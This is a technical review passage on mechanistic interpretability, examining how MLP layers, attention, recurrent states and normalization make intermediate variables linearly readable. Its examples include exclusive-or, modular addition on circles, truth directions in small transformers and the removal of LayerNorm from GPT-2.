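Success depends heavily on how the edit is made. With Mamba-2's state, the new method succeeded on 258 of 335 trials, while an earlier method, which swaps the activations' coordinates along the two directions, succeeded on only 1.

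High success rates on this test are not very surprising, because the lens picks out the directions that make the model more likely to produce a given word. Adding the direction for Brazil could raise the score of "Brazil" without changing any variable that the model uses in further computation. A test for an intermediate variable has to check whether the edit changes an answer that depends on the concept. For instance, if the model has to identify Einstein and then give his first name, replacing the direction for Einstein with the one for Newton should produce "Isaac", not "Newton".

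On 90 questions of this kind, editing the state alone made Mamba-3 give the right new answer 16 times. It gave that answer once without an edit and once with each set of random directions. The 16 successes are more substantial given that Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the original questions correctly. The same edit worked only once in Mamba-1 and twice in Mamba-2, though editing the residual stream in Mamba-2 produced 12 correct answers.

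Editing both places together in Mamba-3 produced no correct answers to the two-step questions, even though it made the model name the new concept in 93% of the category trials. On the two-step questions, the models often gave the new concept itself as the answer. Editing the state alone in Mamba-3 therefore gives the best evidence here that a model without attention uses a linear direction in its recurrent state as an intermediate variable, but this evidence comes from one model and a minority of questions.

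## What do MLP layers contribute?

An MLP layer works on one token's vector at a time, whereas attention and recurrent states carry information from one token to another. It can compute a variable that no linear function of its input vector could recover. Storing that variable doesn't require an MLP layer, since residual connections, a recurrent state or even a plain matrix multiplication can do it.

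Some variables don't need a nonlinear step. In the grid-walker transformers, attention computed the coordinates by averaging, and the MLP layer then reshaped them. Other variables depend on a product of two inputs, which no weighted sum can produce.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

The exclusive-or of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network stores each bit in its own coordinate. Any affine function $g(a, b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ satisfies

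$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0),$$

because both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. A linear probe for the exclusive-or would need $g$ to be below some threshold at both points on the left and above it at both points on the right. The two sides then couldn't be equal, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

A single ReLU neuron solves the problem. The neuron $\phi(a + b - 1)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU function, is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the exclusive-or is $a + b - 2\,\phi(a + b - 1)$.

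| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ | $\phi(a + b - 1)$ | $a + b - 2\,\phi(a + b - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the layer writes the neuron's output to an empty coordinate, an affine function of $a$, $b$ and that coordinate recovers the exclusive-or. A residual connection keeps $a$ and $b$ available. Without a residual connection, a second neuron could compute $\phi(a + b)$, which equals $a + b$ because the bits are never negative.

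The same problem arises in Othello. If a network stored a disc's colour along one direction and whose turn it is along another, it would need a nonlinear step to make "mine" and "yours" linearly readable.

### What attention can compute without an MLP layer

The nonlinear step doesn't have to come from an MLP layer, because attention weights depend on the tokens. Suppose two earlier tokens hold $b$ and $1 - b$, and an attention head attends to the first when $a = 0$ and to the second when $a = 1$. Its output is

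$$(1 - a)\,b + a\,(1 - b) = a + b - 2ab,$$

which is the exclusive-or. The product $ab$ appears because $a$ sets the attention weight and $b$ sets the value that the weight multiplies. Softmax weights never quite reach 0 or 1, but with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the output is either 0.99 or 0.01, which a probe can easily tell apart.

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proved that attention heads can reproduce a whole MLP layer, using one head for each neuron. For example, a head can attend to only the current token and a blank one. If the current token's score is higher by $z$, softmax gives it a weight of $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. If its value is also $z$ and the blank token's value is 0, the output is $z/(1 + e^{-z})$, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The proof uses an unusual rule for which tokens each head can attend to. The conversion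 also greatly increases the number of heads, since an MLP layer has many more neurons than an attention layer has heads.

Ordinary attention can replace MLP layers surprisingly well in small language models. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer transformer with 24.1 million parameters and no MLP layers. After 105 billion tokens of training, they compared it with three standard transformers, each matched to it in a different way.

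| What the standard transformer matches | Layers | Parameters | Its advantage in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87.1 million | 0.470 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24.1 million | 0.005 |

The last figure comes from two pairs of runs that agreed closely. In a third pair, the standard transformer became unstable late in training and did worse than the attention-only one. Removing MLP layers therefore substantially worsens performance if nothing replaces them, but using the same number of parameters for more attention layers recovers almost all of the lost performance.

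Ndubuaku and colleagues also prove a limit on what these models can compute. When a sequence has only one token, its attention weight must be 1, so each layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, apart from the scaling factor from normalization. Nearly all of the nonlinearity in these models comes from comparing tokens.

This fits with where the attention-only model still did worse. On a sample of documents, most of which both models had seen in training, its loss was 0.038 higher than the other model's on the questions, where there is little context to draw on, and slightly lower on the rest of the text. In a separate pair of models trained on web text, the attention-only model's loss was 0.040 higher. The study measures loss and doesn't probe for intermediate variables.

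### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a standard test of how networks compute a new variable. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by $n$. With $n = 12$, 9 + 5 gives 2, as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Trained networks often place the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi f a/n$, where the whole number $f$ is called the frequency. With $n = 12$ and $f = 1$, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). Adding a number then means rotating by its angle, so adding 5 to 9 gives 270 + 150 = 420 degrees. This is the same position as 60 degrees, which represents 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

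Rotation requires products, though. If the two angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

In the example, the first line gives $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and the second gives $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees. No affine function of the two original points can compute the resulting point for every pair.

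Once the activations contain this point, a linear classifier can read the answer $c$. It gives each candidate $k$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(c-k)}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi f c}{n}\cos\frac{2\pi f k}{n} + \sin\frac{2\pi f c}{n}\sin\frac{2\pi f k}{n}.$$

For a given candidate $k$, the factors that contain $k$ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates. If $f$ and $n$ have no common factor, the score is highest only when $k = c$. The answer therefore lies in a plane in activation space, and linear probes can recover both coordinates. But a linear regression predicting $c$ as a number from 0 to 11 would fail, because 11 and 0 are neighbours on the circle.

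When $n$ is large, a single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With $n = 97$ and $f = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. With $f = 10$, those neighbours score only 0.80, but other wrong answers score close to 1. Networks therefore tend to use several frequencies at once, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

### Which layer does the multiplication?

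In a separate 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues found these circles in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and attributed the multiplication to attention. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, in which attention only adds the two points and the MLP layer must perform the remaining computation.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that trained networks use the sum in both cases. They compared transformers with learned attention weights, transformers with fixed uniform attention, and MLPs that receive the sum of the two embeddings directly. In one example of each, they grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and analysed the inputs to one group. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the disc expected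 from adding points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. Although attention could supply the product, the MLP layer supplies it in these networks.

A linear probe can't recover the answer from the sum of the two points. For 9 and 5, the sum is (−0.87, −0.5), at 210 degrees, halfway between the two points. The answer to 1 + 1 is also 2, but its sum is (1.73, 1), at 30 degrees, in the opposite direction. Every answer has sums on opposite sides of the origin like this, so a linear probe has the same difficulty as with exclusive-or.

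The MLP layer has to double the angle, which sends both 210 and 30 degrees to 60 degrees. Four ReLU neurons can do this roughly. If $(x, y)$ is the sum of the two points, then

$$\phi(x) + \phi(-x) - \phi(y) - \phi(-y) = |x| - |y|$$

has the same sign as the cosine of the doubled angle. It is 0.37 for 9 + 5 and 0.73 for 1 + 1, and the cosine for the answer 2 is 0.5. For 0 + 5 it is −0.37, and the cosine for 5 is −0.87.

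More neurons give a better approximation. If each neuron computes $\phi(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)$ for its own direction $\theta$, and its output is weighted by $\cos 2\theta$, then with many evenly spaced directions the sum approaches a multiple of the length of $(x, y)$ times the cosine of twice its angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the calculation in ReLU MLPs as this kind of numerical integration, after earlier work had left the MLP layer unexplained. The length is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. This is another reason to use several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

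In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19, where addition is modulo 59 and the answer is 36. The model had two attention layers, with residual connections but no normalization, followed by a single MLP layer. They used linear probes to find where the answer becomes readable.

The first attention layer copies each variable's name to the number assigned to it, where a linear probe can read the name. The second attention layer fetches the two numbers to be added. Just before the MLP layer, the vector at the final token pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the two numbers' contributions. Linear probes failed to predict the answer there but succeeded after the MLP layer. When Exoo and colleagues passed only the sum of the contributions through the MLP and output layers, the result was right for 99.94%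 of all pairs of numbers.

The probes' success after the MLP layer is expected, since the network's output layer is linear and has to read the answer there. Their failure before the MLP layer is more informative, because attention had already brought in both numbers. In this network, attention moves variables that are already linearly readable, and the MLP layer computes a new one. The detailed analysis covers a single training run.

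### The same circles in other architectures

Researchers have also found circles or waves in networks with neither attention nor residual connections. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compares plain four-layer MLPs with a one-layer transformer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) studies MLPs with a single hidden layer, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) studies a plain recurrent network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

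The studies measured different things, which affects what they show about linear codes. The table covers only their networks without attention or residual connections.

| Study | Network | Measured on | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | MLPs, four layers | Embeddings | Five frequencies hold about 75% of the energy |
| Swaroop | MLPs, one hidden layer | Weights | Matching waves for inputs and output |
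| Rangamani | Recurrent network, one layer | Embeddings, output weights and hidden states | The same six frequencies throughout |
| McCracken and colleagues | MLPs, one to four layers | Inputs to neurons | Waves in each of the two numbers |

Manir and Rupa measured the share of the embeddings' energy (their total squared size) that lies in the five strongest frequencies. The share was 74.7% in an MLP with GELU, 75.6% in one with ReLU and 98.5% in the transformer. An even spread over all frequencies would give about 10%. One of the transformer's five frequencies was zero, which is a constant offset and not a circle. Each measurement comes from a single run.

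Embeddings are learned inputs, so this shows that the MLPs also place numbers on circles, but not that they represent the answer on one.

In Manir and Rupa's experiments, all five four-layer GELU networks failed to generalize in one set of runs, but all five succeeded when the layers were wider, the learning rate higher and the penalty on large weights weaker. The earlier failure therefore depended on these settings, not just on the missing residual connections. This undermines their conclusion that four-layer MLPs consistently fail to generalize and that deeper networks need residual connections and normalization. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) likewise reports that an MLP without attention or a residual stream did as well as a transformer on modular multiplication and generalized faster. The MLP received the two embeddings side by side, so it didn't need attention to bring them together.

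Swaroop found that each hidden neuron's input weights for the first number form a wave as that number varies, and that its input weights for the second number and its output weights form waves of the same frequency. The output wave peaks where the rotation rule predicts. A neuron that responds most strongly to 9 and 5, for example, gives the largest boost to 14. The input waves were nearly square, switching between two values, whereas earlier work had found smooth waves.

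These waves were present even in networks that failed to generalize. When Swaroop gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels, the networks were right on only 0.40% of new pairs. Replacing their weights with perfect waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy to 95.8%. But wave-patterned weights don't guarantee that a variable is linearly readable from the activations, and Swaroop didn't test this with probes.

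Swaroop's networks used nearly all of the 48 possible frequencies, compared with six in Rangamani's recurrent network. McCracken and colleagues found that this difference comes from the embeddings and the depth. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses about $n/2$ frequencies, but adding either learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. So a network doesn't need attention to hold the answer in only a few planes.

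Rangamani's study has the most direct evidence of a linear code because it measured the hidden state. The network took two numbers and an equals sign as input, updating its state with tanh at each step. Rangamani normalized the final state and projected it onto the directions that the output layer reads. For each of the six frequencies, the result matched a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the answer's angle, with an error of 0.3% to 1.7%.

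The network also used these frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output layer left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing four cut it to 28.3%, and removing all six cut it to chance. An accurate network must make the answer linearly readable just before its output layer, but it doesn't have to use circles. The recurrent network had no separate MLP layer, so tanh and the recurrent update performed the nonlinear computation.

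McCracken and colleagues measured the input to each neuron's nonlinear function. This input is an affine function of the activations the layer receives, so any variable that a neuron takes as its input is linearly readable from those activations. In the first MLP layer of every architecture, almost every neuron's input was a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. In later layers of the deeper transformers, some neurons also received the cosine of the answer's angle, so these transformers had made that cosine linearly readable before their last layer.

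The deeper MLPs didn't seem to need this. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to all their neurons with separate waves in the two numbers, the networks remained 100% accurate. This doesn't rule out a linear code for the answer in the middle layers, because the researchers didn't probe for one.

They argue that all these networks follow one general algorithm, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a larger number from its remainders for small divisors. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to identify it.

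### A square that attention can look up

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. They located the intermediate variable $a^2$ in the attention layer, not in the MLP layer.

Attention could produce the square by lookup, which is simpler than learning to multiply. The square depends on a single token, and the network has a separate embedding for each of the 113 possible values of $a$. The embeddings have 128 dimensions, enough for all 113 to be linearly independent. If they are, a matrix can map each one to any vector, so the square can be a linear function of the embedding even though it is nonlinear in $a$. Attention's value and output matrices can therefore work as a lookup table for squares.

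Linear probes are misleading here for the same reason. They could recover $a^2$ almost from the start of training, long before the network generalized, and could recover $b^2$ with 100% accuracy even though the task never uses it. A linear probe can recover any function of a single token from these embeddings, whether or not the network has computed it.

Circuit probing avoids this by searching for a subset of a layer's weights whose outputs form a separate cluster for each value of the variable. For example, 2 and 111 have the same square modulo 113, so their outputs should be nearly the same. Lepori and colleagues gave a simple classifier one example of each square and tested it on other inputs. Its accuracy on $a^2$ rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network's generalization became nearly perfect only around epoch 17,500. For $b^2$, the classifier reached only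 54.9%, compared with the 50% achievable by recognizing the tokens alone. In the MLP layer, the results for $a^2$ were erratic.

In another experiment, the network had to compute $a^2 - b^2$, which it could also do by multiplying $a + b$ by $a - b$. After the attention layer, linear probes recovered both squares with 100% accuracy, but $a + b$ and $a - b$ with 0% accuracy. Edits to the squares changed the answer as expected at least 98% of the time, compared with 1% for edits to the sum and difference. This fits the lookup explanation, because the sum and difference depend on both tokens and would need a nonlinear step before a linear probe could recover them.

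A lookup table works only if the possible tokens form a fixed list. The forecasting transformer PatchTST takes patches of real numbers as tokens, so it can't use a lookup table, and its MLP layers did the nonlinear computation.

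## Does normalization create, preserve or distort linear structure?

Like an MLP layer, normalization is nonlinear and works on each token's vector separately, but its only nonlinear step is dividing the vector by its size. This step can distort a linear code, leave it intact or create one, depending on how the network stores the variable.

### What dividing by size does to a variable

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the two common versions are

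$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that current language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm. Apart from scaling by $\gamma$, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt d$.

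Only the division can affect what a linear probe reads, because the other steps are affine. Suppose a network stores a variable $r$ as the vector $(1, r)$. Dividing by the length gives:

| $r$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) |
| After | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.24, 0.97) |

The second coordinate keeps the order of the values but not their equal spacing, since the steps shrink from 0.19 to 0.05 to 0.02. An affine function of both coordinates can fit $r$ = 1, 2 and 3 exactly, because it has three adjustable numbers. But that function gives 3.67 for $r = 4$ and never exceeds about 6.4, however large $r$ becomes. Normalization therefore makes a count with a wide range harder to read with a linear regression.

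Normalization affects yes-or-no variables less. To test whether $r$ is above 2.5, a probe can check whether the second coordinate is more than 2.5 times the first. Normalization divides both by the same positive number, so the answer doesn't change. The same method works for any linear classifier if some direction has the same nonzero reading on every input before normalization, as the first coordinate does here, because the classifier can use that direction in place of its constant term.

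Normalization erases a variable stored only in a vector's length, like the difference between (2, 1) and (6, 3) in the toy network of the first section. Adding a third coordinate that always equals 1 before normalization would preserve it. Dividing (2, 1, 1) by its length makes the third coordinate 0.41, while dividing (6, 3, 1) by its length makes it 0.15, so the third coordinate now depends on the original vector's length.

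Models also differ in where they normalize. BERT normalizes the residual stream after each addition, while GPT-2 normalizes only the copy passed to each layer, so the vectors in its stream keep their original lengths. A probe on GPT-2's stream may therefore recover a variable more accurately than the next layer can.

The distortion from normalization hardly matters for syntax in GPT-2. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps to the stream and to its normalized copies. Under these maps, the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. The best map on the stream recovered 77.6% of the tree's links, and the best map on the normalized copies recovered 77.4%. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest layers, where the stream's vectors become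 much longer.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that linear probes of pretrained image transformers worked best on the normalized inputs to MLP layers when the new images closely resembled the pretraining data. When the images differed substantially, activations inside the MLP layers worked better.

### How normalization can make truth linearly readable

Normalization can create linear structure. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for true statements and either 2 or −2 for false ones, while another is always 1. The point for true statements, (0, 1), lies halfway between the points for false ones, (2, 1) and (−2, 1), so no linear probe can separate them. Dividing each point by its length gives (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45), and a threshold on the second coordinate then separates true from false. More generally, *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves that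 linear layers alone can't improve a certain bound on how easily a linear function separates two classes, and shows that LayerNorm can.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found this mechanism in small transformers. Researchers had already found directions in large language models that separate true from false statements on many topics, but didn't know how training produces them.

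Their explanation starts from the fact that false statements tend to appear together in the data, so a statement is more likely to be false if the previous one was. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

Their artificial data exaggerate this pattern. Each example has four tokens, $x\ y\ x'\ y'$, which are two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as France, Paris, Italy, Rome. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Checking whether $y$ fits $x$ therefore helps a model predict $y'$, because it shows whether the memorized attribute of $x'$ is likely to come next. The truth of the first pair is an intermediate variable, since it is never given in the input and the model has to compute it.

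The simplest model has one attention layer that gives equal weight to every token so far, and no MLP layer. At position $t$ it computes

$$F_t = U\,N\Big(e_{z_t} + p_t + \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t} W(e_{z_s} + p_s)\Big).$$

Here $e_{z_t}$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$, $p_t$ marks the position, $N$ divides a vector by its length, and $U$ computes a score for each possible next token. Each token has one coordinate for its embedding, $e$, and another for its score, $u$. Each position has its own coordinate. Training changes only $W$, the value matrix.

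Write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ for the subject that $y$ belongs to. After training, $W$ has roughly this structure, with positive coefficients:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y.$$

A subject raises the score of its correct attribute and subtracts its own embedding. An attribute adds the embedding of its correct subject and lowers its own score. $W$ also maps the position vectors to general score shifts that favour attributes after a subject and subjects after an attribute.

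Suppose all four coefficients are 1. For France and Paris, everything cancels because the France embedding and the Paris score both appear once with each sign. For France and Rome, four separate terms remain, forming a vector of length 2. In general, the squared length of this sum is greater for a false pair than for a true one by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

At the position of $y$, attention halves the sum and the residual connection adds $e_y$ and $p_2$. If the general shifts in the scores cancel, the result is:

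| | Squared length | Position coordinate before normalization | Position coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| False pair | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

Before normalization, no linear probe can separate all true pairs from all false ones, whatever the values in $W$, because the vector is the sum of a part that depends on $x$ and a part that depends on $y$. The vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, which rules out a linear separation just as it did for exclusive-or. After normalization, a threshold on the position coordinate separates them.

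Normalization creates the linear separation, but not the information it relies on. Attention and the value matrix have already made the vectors for false pairs longer than those for true pairs, and a nonlinear probe could detect this. Normalization turns the difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction. Nothing else in this model could do this, because the attention weights are fixed and there is no MLP layer. In a full transformer, an MLP layer could also do it.

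Normalization also makes the prediction much more confident after a true pair than after a false one. At the second subject, $x'$, the vector for a false sequence has large entries for the two mismatched subjects. In a true sequence these entries cancel, so the vector is shorter, and normalizing it makes the score of the correct attribute relatively large.

### When the truth direction appears

During training, the model learns the parts of the value matrix in order: first which attribute goes with each subject, then the two subtractions, and finally the link from each attribute back to its subject. For a simplified version, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce this structure, and they show that most of it depends on normalization. One explanation is that normalization makes the scores depend only on the vector's direction, so training can favour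 the correct attribute either by increasing its score or by shrinking the rest of the vector, such as the subject's embedding.

They also trained models with learned embeddings and attention on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of sequences true. Averaged over five seeds, the one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. Around the same time, the model became less confident after a false pair. Probes on the vectors before normalization did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

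The linear code appeared later when 99.9% of sequences were true and never appeared when all of them were, although it still did in the simplest model, whose attention is fixed. This is probably because a model with learned attention can ignore the first pair when that pair carries no useful information. Transformers with MLPs and two to nine layers, trained on sentences stating facts, also memorized first and developed a linear code for truth later.

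Evidence from large pretrained models is stronger for the existence of the truth direction than for the role of normalization. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. A statement's correct ending was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more likely again.

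None of these results tests normalization. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs that normalization creates the separation and found none. Truth became linearly readable gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible origin of truth directions, and the Pythia result suggests it isn't the main one in large models.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

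In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm's nonlinearity from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation, which differs for each token, with a fixed average, so that each LayerNorm became an affine map. Changing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned after each step. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between the final vectors at different positions.

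The table compares these models' loss on held-out web text with that of models fine-tuned for the same number of steps but with LayerNorm left in.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The increase in loss is small, about 0.03 for the largest model, but longer fine-tuning didn't remove it. The modified GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few sequences from the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its median loss there was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model, but these sequences raised its average to 130. Excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text eliminated the failures.

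Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small reduced the average error of direct logit attribution, an interpretability method, from 49% of the average true effect to zero. The method estimates how much a component contributes directly to the output scores. It treats the final normalization's scaling factor as fixed, but removing a component also changes that factor. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and one component wrote (3, 0). The method divides by the full vector's length, 5, and estimates a contribution of (0.6, 0). Without the component, the vector would be (0, 4), and normalization would change the result from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). The component's real contribution is therefore (0.6, −0.2), even though it wrote nothing to the second coordinate.

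Attribution patching did not improve. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one prompt's activations with another's, so it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activations. Its errors must come mainly from nonlinear parts of the model other than normalization, such as attention weights and MLP layers.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium also disabled its "confidence neurons". These neurons change the final vector's length while affecting all the output scores about equally, so they influence the model's confidence through normalization. Replacing their activations with averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The truth model of Ravfogel and colleagues also controls confidence through vector length, so normalization may help control confidence in real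 language models even if it doesn't create their truth directions.

Baroni and colleagues didn't probe for intermediate variables, but their models without LayerNorm predict text almost as well as the originals. Any linear codes the models need must therefore either survive LayerNorm's removal or have replacements that fine-tuning can find quickly.

### Why removal after training is easier

These results show that a trained GPT-2 can work without normalization, not that training could have produced the same model without it. Fine-tuning started from weights learned with LayerNorm, which an untrained network doesn't have. It then had to adjust them so that the vectors' standard deviations varied less, since dividing by a constant is equivalent to normalizing if those standard deviations are all the same. Even after training, some attempts to remove normalization failed because the gradients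 exploded. When Jeong and colleagues trained a small transformer without normalization from the start, it diverged.

Removing normalization from a trained network won't show whether it was needed during training to form a linear code. In the truth model, for example, normalization shapes the value matrix during training.

Some networks can be trained without dividing by length, however. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced normalization with a function applied to each entry separately, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. An image transformer trained from scratch with this function reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, versus 82.3% with LayerNorm. Training failed with a plain linear function, but accuracy was about 82% with a linear function cut off at fixed limits. Training this model seems to require only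 some way to keep activations from growing too large.

Some tasks require dividing a vector by its length. Power iteration, for example, finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result to length one. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a transformer layer without LayerNorm can't learn to perform this step exactly.

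### A linear relationship that normalization breaks

In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) give a theoretical case where normalization is the obstacle. They construct a transformer with fixed internal weights that can imitate any transformer in a given class if it receives suitable input embeddings, which encode the weights of the transformer being imitated.

The proof requires the two networks' activations to stay linearly related from layer to layer. Residual connections preserve this relationship because they only add another linear path, which the proof treats as an extra attention head that copies its input. Gated MLP layers are nonlinear, but they also preserve it because the construction ensures that the inputs to each nonlinear function match those in the target network, so the outputs match.

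LayerNorm breaks the linear relationship between the fixed transformer's vectors and its target's because the fixed transformer has extra coordinates, which change the mean and variance. Division by length alone shows the problem. Suppose the target's vector is (3, 4) and the fixed transformer's is (3, 4, 12), so dropping the last entry recovers the target's vector. After each network divides its vector by its length, the vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). Dropping the last entry now gives a vector that is too short by a factor of 2.6, and this factor varies between inputs.

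The relationship is between the activations of two networks, so the result doesn't show that normalization stops a linear probe from reading a variable. In the example, the shortened vector still points in the right direction, which is enough for a probe to read many yes-or-no variables.

Normalization often raised accuracy in these experiments. One task was to find the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, then repeat the search from that token. A fully trained transformer with only attention and residual connections was right 58.4% of the time, and adding LayerNorm raised this to 100%. Adding MLP layers instead also gave 100%. But on a task about balanced parentheses, LayerNorm lowered accuracy from 100% to 93%.

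### Keeping every vector at length one

Modular addition is a natural test of how much a network needs vector length, because the network can represent each answer as a point on a circle. If the circle is centred on the origin, all its points have the same length, so dividing by length doesn't distort the circle. Small networks trained on this task often memorize the training examples first and generalize much later, a delay called grokking.

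Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition without LayerNorm and with LayerNorm in different places. In their main comparison, every version, including the one without LayerNorm, generalized and learned embeddings with the periodic pattern of numbers on circles. LayerNorm mainly affected learning speed, which was highest when only the MLP layer's input was normalized.

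They also found that the version without LayerNorm relied on vector length to memorize. Rescaling the MLP layer's input to length one raised the training loss sharply while the network was memorizing, but less after it generalized. The network seems to have used direction instead for the general solution.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, rescaled the residual stream to length one before every layer and after every addition. This keeps the stream on a sphere, whereas standard normalization usually rescales only the copy that a layer reads. The network computed each answer's score from the cosine similarity between the final vector and a vector for that answer, so the scores also had a fixed range. The table shows how many passes through the training data the network needed before it generalized, averaged over ten seeds.

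| Learning rate | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Sphere, no penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 | 51,240 | 2,480 |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 | 7,300 | 820 |

Limiting the output scores doesn't explain the whole difference, because a LayerNorm network with a normalized output matrix still generalized late. The networks on the sphere also learned the circular solution. The cosine and sine of the answer's angle at a single frequency explained up to 63% of the variance in their MLP activations, compared with 54% for LayerNorm. A network can therefore represent the answer on circles without using vector length.

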